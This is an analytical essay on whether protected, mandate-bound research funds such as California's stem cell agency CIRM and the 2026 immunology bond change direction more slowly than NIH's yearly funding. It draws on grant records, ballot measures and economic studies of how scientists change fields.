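An expert committee of the US National Academies reviewed CIRM in the Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013). The committee praised CIRM for awarding more than $1.3 billion quickly and thoughtfully, and described its programmes as "responsive to scientific advances occurring outside of California". This only partly supports the evidence from the grants, because the committee examined CIRM's priorities and procedures and did not evaluate individual awards.

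The committee also noted that several disease teams "do not fit neatly into what is generally considered stem cell research". These teams extended more conventional treatments and had little connection to the basic research CIRM had funded. The committee did not object. It thought the stem cell field was too young to offer enough treatments ready for development, and that CIRM was under pressure to show progress.

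The committee criticised CIRM for neglecting some areas that the law allowed it to fund. CIRM's 2006 plan had set aside $25.5 million over ten years for research on the social and ethical implications of stem cells, but it had spent very little of this by 2012. Companies had received only about 6 per cent of its budget. CIRM's managers could have corrected both shortfalls without a change in the law.

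The review also shows how CIRM had divided its money among kinds of spending by 2012:

| Purpose | Awards, 2006–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and core resources | $332.2m | 25.9% |
| Training and career development | $295.6m | 23.1% |
| Basic research | $252.6m | 19.7% |
| Translational research | $173.6m | 13.6% |
| Development of treatments | $226.6m | 17.7% |
| Total | $1,280.6m | 100% |

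Almost half the money had gone into buildings and people. CIRM needed separate buildings at first because scientists feared that federal rules would keep some stem cell work out of laboratories built with federal money. In June 2007, it gave 17 institutions $50.5 million for space devoted to embryonic research (California Healthline's *Stem Cell Agency Earmarks $50.5 Million for Research Facilities*). In 2008, it gave another $271 million for larger buildings.

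CIRM could not take this money back, but a laboratory that can grow embryonic cells can usually grow iPS cells too. The buildings tied CIRM to cell biology and to the universities that owned them much more than to embryonic cells. They would have been far less useful to a fund that wanted to move into drug chemistry or public health.

CIRM could still redirect money it had not yet committed. In 2012 its board considered two ways of dividing it, and both gave about 60 per cent to developing treatments, compared with 18 per cent until then. One of them gave nothing more to training or facilities.

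### Why CIRM changed course

There is little sign that reviewers used the vital research exception to fund work outside the priority, though that would be the simplest legal explanation. CIRM had treated iPS cells as part of its normal programme since the New Cell Lines call. The Institute of Medicine's account of grant review describes reviewers moving applications up or down the rankings by a simple majority and mentions no two-thirds vote. Neither does CIRM's announcement of the 2009 disease teams. The three cancer drug projects look like the strongest candidates for the exception. But if CIRM counted them as stem cell research because their targets were cancer stem cells, its reviewers could have approved them by an ordinary vote.

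On 9 March 2009 President Obama lifted the 2001 limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, which should have weakened the case for giving that research priority. By then the first iPS awards were nine months old and CIRM had opened its disease team competition, whose first deadline, for teams with Canadian partners, was 25 February. Federal money was also slow to arrive. NIH approved the first 13 lines under the new rules on 2 December, and until then 31 of its grants for embryonic research, worth $21 million, were on hold (Akst, *27 more hESC lines head for OK*, The Scientist, 4 December 2009). The new federal policy may have influenced the reviewers who met in September 2009, but it better explains what CIRM did from 2010 onwards.

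A change of leadership does not fully explain CIRM's turn towards treatments. Tarne links the turn to the updated strategic plan of Alan Trounson, who became president in January 2008, but California Stem Cell Report (2007) was already describing the planned disease team and cell line rounds in October 2007. Trounson had also argued for more embryonic lines in his first months in the job. His plan did put more money and emphasis behind clinical work, and the board approved it on the same day as the disease teams.

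Pressure for clinical results best explains the 2009 awards. CIRM had a ten-year supply of bond money, and the campaign for Proposition 71 had promised cures. CIRM's chairman, Robert Klein, spoke in 2010 of teams working "under the pressure of a four-year time table" (CIRM's *Stem cell agency commits $243 million*). Doctors had decades of experience with bone marrow transplants, which depend on blood-forming stem cells, while embryonic treatments had barely reached patients. A competition that required teams to be ready for a trial within four years favoured the cells with a longer record in patients.

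The funding rounds offer a rough test. In April 2009, when CIRM asked for early translational research, nine of 15 awards involved embryonic cells. Six months later, when it asked for treatments close to trials, four of 14 did. Clinical pressure would produce that difference. But the embryonic share also fell within the early translational programme, to five of 19 awards in 2010, although the stage of research had not changed. By then iPS methods had improved and NIH was supporting new embryonic lines, and either could have caused the fall. Each round made too few awards to separate the two explanations.

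If the deadline was the main cause in 2009, CIRM's limited life shaped that round more than its mandate did. The deadline was not clearly a better influence. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought CIRM's clinical goals for 2012 onwards were unrealistic, given how long treatments take to develop and how often early trials fail. A fund that must show results before its money runs out may abandon its first method sooner, but it may also abandon a slower method that would have worked better.

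### What locked and what did not

The legal text did not keep CIRM in embryonic research. Its staff could include iPS cells in the priority when they drafted a call for applications, and the board could approve large awards for other cells. The mandate did keep the money in what CIRM called stem cell research, but the cancer drug projects suggest that this category was defined broadly.

The board could have protected the founding priority, and in 2008 it strongly defended that priority in its dispute with the legislature. But the following year it approved a round dominated by other methods. Board members did influence which projects won. By October 2012 they had heard 62 appeals from applicants, known as extraordinary petitions, and had funded 20 of them. There is no sign in those appeals that members favoured embryonic cells.

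Spending on buildings was much harder to reverse, and it tied a quarter of CIRM's awards to particular sites. Researchers were also slow to change which embryonic lines they used, but so were scientists without protected funding. Neither the buildings nor these habits held back the growth of iPS research at CIRM.

CIRM was early compared with clinical practice. It gave one of its first disease team awards to an iPS treatment nine years before the worldwide switch that Kobold and colleagues found in clinical studies.

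It is much harder to say whether CIRM would have moved faster without protection, because award lists omit rejected applications. CIRM received fifty applications for its New Cell Lines round and could fund only about a third of them. If most of the rejected applications were for iPS cells, the quota for embryonic lines slowed CIRM's move to the new method, and if most were for embryonic lines, the quota for alternatives sped it up.

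Other US states are the closest thing to a comparison group. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared publications on embryonic stem cells in states that funded the research from 2005 or 2006, including California, with those in states that began later or never did. Output followed similar trends across the groups until about 2007, then rose sharply in the early-funding states and fell in those that never funded the research. California alone produced 30 per cent of the country's embryonic stem cell papers.

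State money therefore probably increased embryonic research, as the founders wanted, although states with strong laboratories may also have been the most willing to pay. The study does not show whether the same money made scientists slower to leave embryonic cells once they had an alternative. To test that, researchers would need to compare how quickly CIRM and a second fund took up iPS cells. The second fund would need to be similar in size, purpose and starting date but depend on yearly budgets, and California created no such fund.

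## Did California write its later research funds differently?

By November 2019 CIRM had $27 million left, according to California Stem Cell Report's *From Royalties to 'Vital' Research Opportunities* (2019). A year later California's voters approved Proposition 14, which gave the agency another $5.5 billion in bonds. The measure won 51.09 per cent of the vote, according to Wikipedia's *2020 California Proposition 14*.

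Proposition 14 loosened most of the rules that had tied CIRM to stem cells, but it also reserved more than a quarter of its money for diseases of the brain and nervous system. In November 2026 voters approved Proposition 38, an $8.4 billion bond for immunology, which restricts its money to one field more tightly than CIRM's founders did.

### A wider exception

CIRM's *The California Stem Cell Research, Treatments, and Cures Initiative of 2020* (2020), the text of Proposition 14, keeps the exception for vital research opportunities. Two-thirds of a quorum of the grant reviewers can still invoke it, but now a majority of a quorum of the board can too, without the reviewers. The board grew from 29 members to 35, so a full quorum is 23 and a majority of that is 12. Members with a conflict of interest don't count towards the quorum. If conflicts left only 11 members eligible, as happened over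 one application in September 2026, five votes could be enough.

In 2008 CIRM had fought a milder change, when Senate Bill 1565 proposed a simple majority of the reviewers.

The 2020 measure also gave examples of vital research: genetics, personalised medicine and "aging as a pathology". It let CIRM recruit reviewers from such fields, whereas Proposition 71 had required stem cell specialists, and an applicant's record in those fields now counts in the scoring. The board may add up to three voting reviewers to a session that needs other expertise. CIRM may also fund categories of research that NIH already supports if the federal money is late or insufficient. By 2021, few of the old rules would have been an obstacle for a geneticist who wanted to work on iPS cells.

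The law kept its old priority for pluripotent and progenitor cell research that lacks federal money. Its definition of pluripotent cells still did not mention reprogramming, but CIRM had been funding iPS research since 2008 anyway.

### New commitments

At least $1.5 billion of the new money must go to diseases of the brain and central nervous system, such as Alzheimer's disease, stroke, epilepsy, schizophrenia and autism. Because the drafters defined this earmark by disease, CIRM can switch from cell transplants to gene therapy within it. But if brain research stalls while kidney research advances quickly, CIRM can't move the money. Legislators could try to change the earmark under the same 70 per cent rule as before, but any amendment must still further the programme's intent, and the measure lists the $1.5 billion among its purposes.

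Several programmes that CIRM had run voluntarily became legal duties. It must expand its network of stem cell clinics and bring back its shared laboratories. It must also set up training and fellowship schemes, and community centres where patients can join clinical trials. Mental health advocates gained two board seats and now hold three of the 12 advocates' seats. They have a natural interest in the brain earmark.

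CIRM resisted a looser mandate in 2008, when it still had most of its first $3 billion to spend. It got one in 2020, after its staff had shrunk from more than 50 to 35 (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020) and it needed voters to fund it again. Proposition 71 set no end date for the agency, but running out of money had a similar effect to a sunset clause, because someone had to write and defend a new text. The drawback was that CIRM had almost nothing to give out for a period.

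### How CIRM now chooses

In September 2023, CIRM began work on its Strategic Allocation Framework, a plan for dividing its remaining money. By October 2024 it had $3.86 billion left, including $1.14 billion under the brain earmark, according to CIRM. Jonathan Thomas, now the agency's chief executive, justified the exercise by citing advances in cell and gene therapy since CIRM's creation.

CIRM carried out much of the plan through "preferences", which affect which diseases and treatments it supports. These preferences influence how billions of dollars are spent, according to *CIRM's $3.9 Billion Priority Review* (2026) by David Jensen, the journalist who runs California Stem Cell Report. By late January 2026, at least 16 scientists had complained to the board, some of them alleging bias or a lack of scientific merit, Jensen reported in *California Effort to Score Big with Stem Cell and Gene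 Therapy Research* (2026). Several directors were sympathetic, according to his *A California Question* (2026).

The board nevertheless used its new approach on 24 September 2026 to turn down an application that scientific reviewers had scored 90 out of 100. Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, had asked for $12 million to run the first trial of a treatment in the womb for Fanconi anaemia, a very rare disease that damages organs. Half of patients die by about the age of 33. CIRM's staff recommended refusing the application, as Jensen reported in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (2026). They cited the small number of patients the trial could reach, the risk of delay and lessons from CIRM's earlier spending on the same disease. They also doubted that the award would take the treatment far enough to attract later funding.

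Members voted nine to one for the staff's position, with one abstention. The other 24 could not take part because of conflicts of interest and a procedure for avoiding them. The lead researcher, Agnieszka Czechowicz, had argued that voters created CIRM so that patients with serious unmet needs would not have to wait for traditional funding. She could apply again in October, but no money would reach her until late 2027.

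Before 2026, the reviewers in practice decided most awards, and directors rarely overturned a positive recommendation. Thomas told the board that staff advice would now go beyond the scientific analysis.

On the same day, directors backed a plan for the last $1.054 billion CIRM expects to spend on clinical work. From 2027, the plan would put more weight on early preparation and on whether a treatment is ready to become a commercial product. The board's final vote was due in December 2026.

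CIRM changed direction under its existing governing text, without needing a vote of the legislature. The resistance came from grantees and applicants, much as we would expect from the lock-in argument, though a complaint about scientific merit can be sound even when the person making it wants a grant. The change also moved power from outside scientists to the agency's staff and, in the Fanconi case, to 11 directors. Nobody can yet tell whether the staff and directors will judge a programme's prospects better than the reviewers. If the preferences prove mistaken, a majority of the board can drop them, a much lower threshold than the one protecting the brain earmark.

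### Proposition 38

Proposition 38 allows California to borrow $8.4 billion for immunology, the study of the body's defences, and immunotherapy, which uses those defences to treat disease. It passed in November 2026 by 54 per cent to 46 (Zinshteyn, *The institute likely to get $4 billion from Prop. 38*, 2026).

The text, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, gives half the money to a single non-profit institute and half to grants for universities and research institutions, but only those with a seat on the council that awards the grants. In each half, at least $2.1 billion must go to immunology research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease.

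The institute has to meet very specific conditions. Its founders must have set it up mainly for immunology before 2025. By then it also needed to be affiliated with a University of California campus whose health system handles more than 35,000 admissions and 3.5 million outpatient visits a year. It needed a site of at least 200,000 square feet by January 2026, as well as $250 million in donations or fundraising commitments.

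Zinshteyn found only one organisation that qualified, the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy, affiliated with the University of California, Los Angeles. Its main funder, the billionaire Gary Michelson, wrote Proposition 38 and gave by far the most to the campaign. The institute had three employees in September 2026, when it should have had more than 50, and it still had no chief executive after the vote.

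CIRM's founders fixed the research field but let the agency pick the grantees. Proposition 38 also fixes a grantee, and the state health department has little room to replace it. The department reviews the funding agreement every five years, but only for compliance. It can end the agreement only if the institute's failures "substantially and materially" frustrate the purposes of the law, and only after giving the institute a chance to correct them. It could not end the agreement just because immunology was no longer a good use of $4 billion.

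All council members must be physicians, scientists or researchers with experience in immunology. They may not vote on grants to their own employers. They must give the highest priority to projects that could yield "the most immediate, accessible, and affordable therapies", which puts basic research at a disadvantage.

The law has no equivalent of the vital research exception. Suppose that in 2031 the most promising treatment for Alzheimer's disease is a drug that stops a toxic protein from forming and has nothing to do with the immune system. CIRM's board could declare it a vital research opportunity by majority vote and fund it from the brain earmark. The Proposition 38 council could not fund it, despite having at least $2.1 billion for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease.

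The council's members might still have some room to fund research outside immunology, because the list of activities they may fund covers genetics, lifestyle factors, gene therapies and early diagnosis. CIRM's reviewers interpreted "stem cell research" to include drugs against cancer stem cells, and a council that wanted to follow the science could interpret "immunology" just as broadly. But immunologists would be making that decision, and it would benefit research that competes with their own.

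Legislators can amend Proposition 38 with two-thirds of each house, less than the 70 per cent required for CIRM, but only another public vote could change how the bond money is allocated or what purposes it serves. The measure also has no end date. Recipients must pay the state 10 per cent of what they earn from their inventions, and once those payments have covered the cost of the bonds, any further income goes into the immunology fund. If the research succeeds, the fund could therefore keep supporting immunology after the bonds are paid off.

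| | Proposition 71 (2004) | Proposition 14 (2020) | Proposition 38 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 billion | $5.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Scope | Stem cell research, with priority for pluripotent and progenitor cells that lack federal money | The same priority, with wider access for genetics, personalised medicine and ageing | Immunology and immunotherapy |
| Earmarks | None by disease or cell type | At least $1.5 billion for the brain and nervous system | Half to one institute; at least $4.2 billion for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease |
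| Exception | Two-thirds of a quorum of reviewers | Two-thirds of a quorum of reviewers, or a majority of a quorum of the board | None |
| Amendment by legislators | 70 per cent of each house and the governor | 70 per cent of each house and the governor | Two-thirds of each house and the governor, but never to change the money's allocation or purposes |
| End | No date | No date | No date; compliance review of the institute every five years |

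### The campaign over Proposition 38

Supporters argued that immunotherapy already works against several cancers and might also work against heart disease or dementia. The measure's opening findings call for "a steady and reliable source of funding", so that shortages do not interrupt research. In July, the American Association of Immunologists announced its endorsement, the first it had given to a state ballot measure (AAI, 2026). Its members stand to gain from the money, but they also know the field.

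Federal cuts strengthened the case for Prop. 38. The Trump administration had cut billions of dollars from medical research at universities and medical centres, according to CBS News' *California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research*. Jensen, in *Voters could fund what Trump and California lawmakers will not* (2026), thought the measure gave clinical researchers some reason for optimism.

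Robert Kaplan signed the argument against the measure in the California Secretary of State's voter guide. He accepted that California might need to replace federal money, but wanted elected officials to weigh all health priorities together. He objected that the measure committed billions to one field "regardless of future needs or discoveries". Other critics focused on who would benefit. One, quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway*, thought the backers were relying on voters to like the sound of the measure.

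Very few voters could have heard any of this from a campaign. One committee supporting the measure reported contributions of $58.2 million by 22 October, and the only committee against it reported $11,990 (California Secretary of State, 2026). The result is therefore weak evidence of how Californians weigh flexibility against protection.

Kaplan describes the text accurately. Steady funding is the supporters' best argument, but it is no reason to choose one institute in advance or to forbid a council from following a discovery into a neighbouring field. The California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research* gives the official estimate that taxpayers will repay $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years.

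### An old priority as insurance

Federal cuts also matter for CIRM's oldest priority, which became less important once NIH began to support new embryonic stem cell lines in 2009. That support has always been limited, because since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the health budget, barring spending on research that destroys embryos. Scientists can use federal grants to work with approved lines but not to make new ones.

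The rest of that support is now less certain. In January 2026 NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions and said it would seek public comment on reducing reliance on embryonic stem cells. Fetal tissue is a different material, but researchers whose grants depend on embryonic lines had reason to take the announcement as a warning.

In that setting, the old clause works like insurance. While NIH pays for embryonic research, the clause directs little money to it. If NIH withdraws, the work regains its priority at CIRM without a vote, and California has laboratories and trained people ready to do the work. Keeping the clause has had little downside, since it never stopped CIRM from funding iPS cells or cancer drugs. Proposition 14's drafters had this in mind in 2020, when they cited new federal restrictions and threats to research budgets as reasons to give CIRM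 more money.

However, most of the protection comes from other parts of the law. Even without the priority, CIRM could fund embryonic work as long as its mandate allowed the research and its money was outside federal control. The priority adds a promise that CIRM will step in, which might persuade a young scientist to keep working on embryonic cells. The priority is also narrow, because federal cuts in 2025 and 2026 reached far beyond stem cells. The permission to fund other research when federal money is late or insufficient applies more widely, and it doesn't require anyone to guess which method will need support.

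CIRM is already paying out, and in June 2026 it approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, the largest in its history, mentioning the uncertainty over federal funding (CIRM (2026)). An article in the Times of San Diego credits the record pace to CIRM's legal isolation from the Trump administration, though any state money would have had that protection. The bonds also protected CIRM from state legislators, who might otherwise have used its budget to fill other gaps.

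The cover is temporary because, at $662 million a year, the $3.86 billion that CIRM had in October 2024 would last less than six years, even without subtracting what it has spent since.

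## Does ordinary yearly funding change direction any faster?

The case against protecting research funding assumes that unprotected funding would have shifted sooner as the science changed. NIH is a good test of this because Congress sets its budget every year and could redirect it each time.

For more than 20 years, NIH spent about a tenth of its budget on AIDS, although no statute fixed that share. In the 2010s, it supported work on the newest ideas less often than work on ideas 10 to 25 years old. NIH changed course within weeks in 2025, but for political reasons. Scientists are also slow to change subjects regardless of who funds them, which explains much of the delay that critics blame on protected funding.

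### A fixed share without a law

NIH and Congress agreed on the AIDS share in the early 1990s, when most patients survived less than a year, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. Congress renewed it through language accompanying the yearly budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2015) explains that Congress steers the agency mainly through such language, in reports that committees attach to spending bills, and seldom through line items or earmarks. These reports aren't legally binding, but an agency has good reason to follow them because the same committees will write its next budget.

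The custom was easy to continue because each year's text could repeat the last, so supporters never had to win a new argument about how much AIDS research deserved. And because the rule set a fixed share of the budget, AIDS money rose whenever the total did. When Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, the AIDS programme had a claim to a tenth of the increase, whatever was happening in AIDS science.

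A fixed share also attracts defenders. In October 2015 Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana criticised AIDS spending at a hearing on the NIH budget. Within weeks Treatment Action Group (2015), an organisation that campaigns for AIDS research, wrote to the senators in charge of that budget to rebut him, arguing that his errors could undermine a review of priorities that NIH had already begun. Any threatened programme can expect lobbying of this kind, but it still made the share harder to change.

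Effective HIV drug combinations arrived in 1996, but the share stayed the same for another 19 years. NIH's director, Francis Collins, wrote in his *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* (2015) that people who started treatment promptly and stayed on it could by then expect to live almost as long as anyone else.

High spending on AIDS may still have been right. Collins counted two million new infections a year worldwide, and there was no vaccine. But the original reason for the share, that almost nobody survived the disease, no longer applied to patients who could get the drugs. No law prevented Congress or NIH from reconsidering the share in 1997 or 2005. Doing so was difficult and could easily be delayed, which is enough to count as lock-in.

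### How the share ended

Collins began by asking what AIDS research should be for, and in May 2014 a working group of experts sent him a report that set priorities for the next three to five years (COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014)). In August 2015 NIH published its priorities for the money it set aside for AIDS. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* summarises the top priorities, which included vaccines, drugs that prevent infection, and less toxic, longer-lasting treatments. Research with no direct connection to HIV infection ranked low.

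Critics outside the agency asked instead why AIDS received more funding than diseases that harm more Americans, such as heart disease. When a member of Congress questioned him, Collins said that NIH was ready to give up the fixed share, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015). In December he told his advisers that no other disease had a set proportion of the budget and that the case for keeping one for AIDS was "not a defensible one", according to a news report reposted by the Ghanaian university KNUST.

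At the same meeting, NIH's Office of AIDS Research presented its review of the AIDS grants due for renewal in the 2016 fiscal year. The news report gives the low-priority group as "about 20%, or 242 of 832" grants, but 242 of 832 is 29 per cent, so one of the figures is wrong. Either way, a large minority of the grants did not fit what NIH now wanted from the programme. The AIDS share was fixed for the budget as a whole, which had left room for a good deal of work only loosely related to AIDS.

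NIH then announced it would drop the 10 per cent rule and move $65 million of that year's AIDS grant money towards ending the epidemic (KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*). Congress left the usual language out of the budget it passed that month. Treatment Action Group's *Countering threats to AIDS research at NIH* (2016) called the change alarming and sudden.

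The first effects were small. The $65 million was about 2 per cent of AIDS spending, and it stayed within AIDS research. Total AIDS spending remained at about $3 billion (KFF, *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16*), while the NIH budget grew by 6.6 per cent to $32.2 billion, according to NIH's institute for infectious diseases (NIAID 2016). The AIDS share therefore fell from nearly 10 per cent to a little over 9. Under the old rule, AIDS would have received roughly $200 million of that year's $2 billion increase. Dropping the rule freed about 0.6 per cent of NIH's budget for other subjects without taking money from existing AIDS programmes.

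Congress still directed money by subject, though in yearly budgets it is far easier to start a new priority than to shrink an old one. The same 2016 budget earmarked $100 million at NIAID for research on drug-resistant bacteria. According to NIAID's minutes, earmarks like this one were the reason growth ranged from 3.9 to 33.4 per cent across NIH's institutes.

### Does NIH fund new ideas?

AIDS is only one case, and a politically unusual one. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2020) covers biomedical research as a whole. Jay Bhattacharya has since become NIH's director.

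The study started with more than 24 million papers and a medical vocabulary of over five million terms. It dated each term by the year it first appeared in the database of papers, and treated a paper as building on the terms in its title and abstract. It sorted the terms into 127 types, such as genes or drugs, and the journals into 125 fields. For each type of term in a paper, it recorded the age of the newest one. If a cardiology paper from 2014 mentions an old gene and another first named in 2009, the recorded age for genes is five years. The study also checked whether each paper acknowledged NIH money, counting only papers whose first author worked in the United States.

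Among nearly a million papers published from 2010 to 2016, NIH supported over 60 per cent of those that built on ideas 10 to 25 years old. It supported about 50 per cent of papers that used only long-established ideas, and the share was similar for some of those that used very recent ones. Work on a new idea was at a disadvantage until the idea was at least seven years old. In the 1990s, papers using very recent ideas were no less likely to have NIH support than those using established ones, so NIH had since become more cautious.

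NIH favoured newer ideas in basic science but hardly at all in clinical work, and papers that mentioned a new drug were much less likely to have NIH support than papers on older drugs. When Packalen and Bhattacharya compared papers only within the same field and type of idea, most of NIH's preference for newer work disappeared, and NIH support for papers using the very newest ideas was well below average. NIH looked innovative largely because it spent heavily on fast-moving areas such as genomics, but it did not pick out the most novel projects within a given area.

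A gap of ten percentage points does not mean that NIH cannot change direction, and the study does not show how much of the gap NIH caused. It covers published papers, which reflect what scientists proposed as well as what reviewers chose. New drugs may also have had less NIH support because companies pay for much of the work on them, which would not be a failing of NIH. Packalen and Bhattacharya call for randomised studies of how funding rules affect novelty.

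Part of the lag comes from how NIH spends its yearly budget. Congress votes the money annually, but a typical research grant lasts four or five years, and NIH normally keeps funding grants it has already made. If all grants ran for five years and the total stayed flat, a fifth of the budget would become available each year. A director who gave half of all new money to a new subject would move only 10 per cent of spending in the first year and would need five years to reach 50 per cent.

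### The price of moving a scientist

Funders can offer money for a subject, but they need researchers to do the work. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, and sometimes requests applications on a topic it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much funding it takes to get scientists to change direction.

He compared the wording of each request with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers, which gave a measure of the distance between them. He then modelled the decision to apply, taking into account that a generous request also attracts more competitors. In outline, a scientist applies when

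p · A > C(d)

where p is the chance of winning, A is the value of the award, and C(d) is the cost of taking up a subject at distance d from past work. If C rises steeply with d, money has to rise steeply too.

Ordinary yearly funding does change direction faster. Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a qualitatively small change, takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures come from the working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives an example of a change about this small, in which a researcher switches from testing a vaccine against one virus to testing a vaccine against another, using the same animal and approach.

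Whether scientists applied depended much less on money than on familiarity with the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists whose past work was in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a funder's request were much more likely to apply. Being in that group had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers concluded that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which might more than make up for the grants' extra cost. Dinerstein, citing the working paper, reports that winners published 16 to 24 per cent more papers, of about the same quality as before, but that many returned to their old interests when the award ended. A one-off call can therefore increase work on a subject for a while without building a lasting field.

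All of this happened at an agency that had a yearly budget and no founding priority to protect. This also helps explain why CIRM could move so easily into iPS cells, which take much the same skills to grow as embryonic cells. A fund that wanted its stem cell biologists to take up drug chemistry would have to pay much more, with or without constitutional protection.

### The pivot penalty

Scientists have good reason to stay where they are. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers moved in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they counted the journals that a new paper cites and compared them with the journals its author had cited before. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

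1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when the mix of journals is the same and 1 when the lists have nothing in common. They then asked how often a paper reached the top 5 per cent by citations for its field and year. About 7 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots did so, compared with about 2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty has grown over five decades, and it appears across fields, career stages and kinds of funding.

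Researchers who pivot by choice may differ from those who stay, so Hill and colleagues also looked at outside shocks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists from many fields began studying the disease. Papers about it attracted more citations than others, but those by scientists whose earlier work was furthest from the subject still did worse than those by scientists whose earlier work was close to it.

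In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of the working paper praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting under-explored. The referee also raised the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as other possible explanations for the penalty, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. The point about benefits matters most for a funder. Low citations for the average newcomer do not show that the move was a mistake, because a new field has to draw people from other fields, and a few of them may open it up for others.

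*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty for changing discipline even in admissions to doctoral programmes, where applicants have hardly any reputation or network to lose. Those who changed and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. Funders who want newcomers might do better to pay for introductions and training than to offer bigger grants.

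### Long grants and new topics

The best-known study of the question, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), suggests that steady support makes researchers more likely to change direction. It compared two ways of funding leading life scientists in the United States. During the study period, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity with a large endowment, appointed scientists for five-year terms (now seven). It let them change projects, treated the first renewal leniently, and gradually wound down support for those it dropped. An NIH grant pays for a project that the scientist has described in advance, and renewal depends on results within a few years.

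HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, so the study compared them with people of similar standing. According to MIT News, these were 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of NIH's MERIT awards, which go to highly promising projects. HHMI scientists produced twice as many papers in the top 5 per cent by citations as the prize winners did. After adjusting for differences in earlier careers, the study estimated that HHMI funding led to 39 per cent more papers overall and 96 per cent more in the top 1 per cent.

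The HHMI scientists also changed subject more, taking up new keywords for their papers at a higher rate. They published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. Exploration should produce both more hits and more flops, whereas more money alone might be expected to raise the quality of all their work.

The study cannot separate the effect of the appointment's length from the effects of the freedom, prestige and additional money that came with it, and HHMI may be good at spotting people who are about to do something new. Gautheron's (2023) study of physicists gives another reason for caution. He found that institutional stability and power within the field kept research agendas steadier, while a more diverse set of collaborators led people to expand and change their interests. How hard a new topic was to learn also affected which ones physicists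 chose.

These findings are compatible. Job security alone doesn't give researchers a reason to change direction, but HHMI combined security with explicit permission to change projects and a tolerance for failure. HHMI is also a durable funder, because its endowment protects the amount and duration of its support. It makes long commitments to people and leaves their topics open, and its purpose, biomedical research, is broad enough for them to follow their fields.

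### When yearly money moves quickly

NIH did change direction fast in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled grants on subjects it disliked, such as diversity and transgender health. Liu, Kadakia and colleagues (2025), in the medical journal *JAMA*, counted 694 grants worth $1.81 billion that NIH ended between 28 February and 8 April. By mid-August the cancellations had cut off funding for 383 clinical trials with more than 74,000 participants, according to a later count by some of the same researchers. No protected fund in California could have changed direction so quickly. But no scientific development in those fields justified the change, and a trial that stops halfway may yield nothing for the money already spent.

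By September 2026, NIH's total budget showed little sign of change, but the total "masks deeper disruptions", according to *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026). One cause is that in 2025 NIH began to pay for many more new grants in full at the start, instead of year by year. A four-year grant of $500,000 a year then uses $2 million of the current budget instead of $500,000, so the same money starts a quarter as many projects. Researchers who win grants are safer from later cuts, but more applicants get no funding.

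The White House also drafted an order to give the president more influence over individual grants. It was backing away from the plan by 23 September, but the idea could return in another form, according to *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026). Researchers have to plan around that possibility.

Such uncertainty did harm even in earlier years, when the interruptions were routine administrative delays, much smaller than the cancellations of 2025. Tham, an economist, studied laboratories whose standard NIH grant ran out before its renewal came through. They cut back their research, though those with other grants coped better. In later work with colleagues, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), he followed the staff of laboratories that depended on one such grant. A gap of more than 30 days made employees three percentage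 points (about 40 per cent) more likely to be no longer working in the United States. Roughly half of those people seem to have left the country for good, and they published far less afterwards.

Sudden funding increases do damage too. The NIH budget doubled from 1998 to 2003 and then stopped growing. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a gradual increase would probably have achieved more. Rapid growth drives up costs, because training researchers and building laboratories takes time, and it causes large disruptions when it slows. Biomedical publications from American laboratories rose steadily during the doubling, but not much faster than before.

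### How much of the lag comes from protection?

The evidence does not support a percentage for how much of the delay protected funding causes, but when a field's methods change, most of the delay seems to come from research itself. Scientists have to learn the new method, reviewers have to be persuaded, and old grants have to run out. NIH, which had no founding priority, took at least seven years to give new ideas as much support as slightly older ones. CIRM, which had constitutional protection, took up iPS cells within months. The comparison favors CIRM, because it could write a call for a method close to its existing work, while the NIH figures cover all of biomedicine. Still, it gives no sign that the protection slowed CIRM down.

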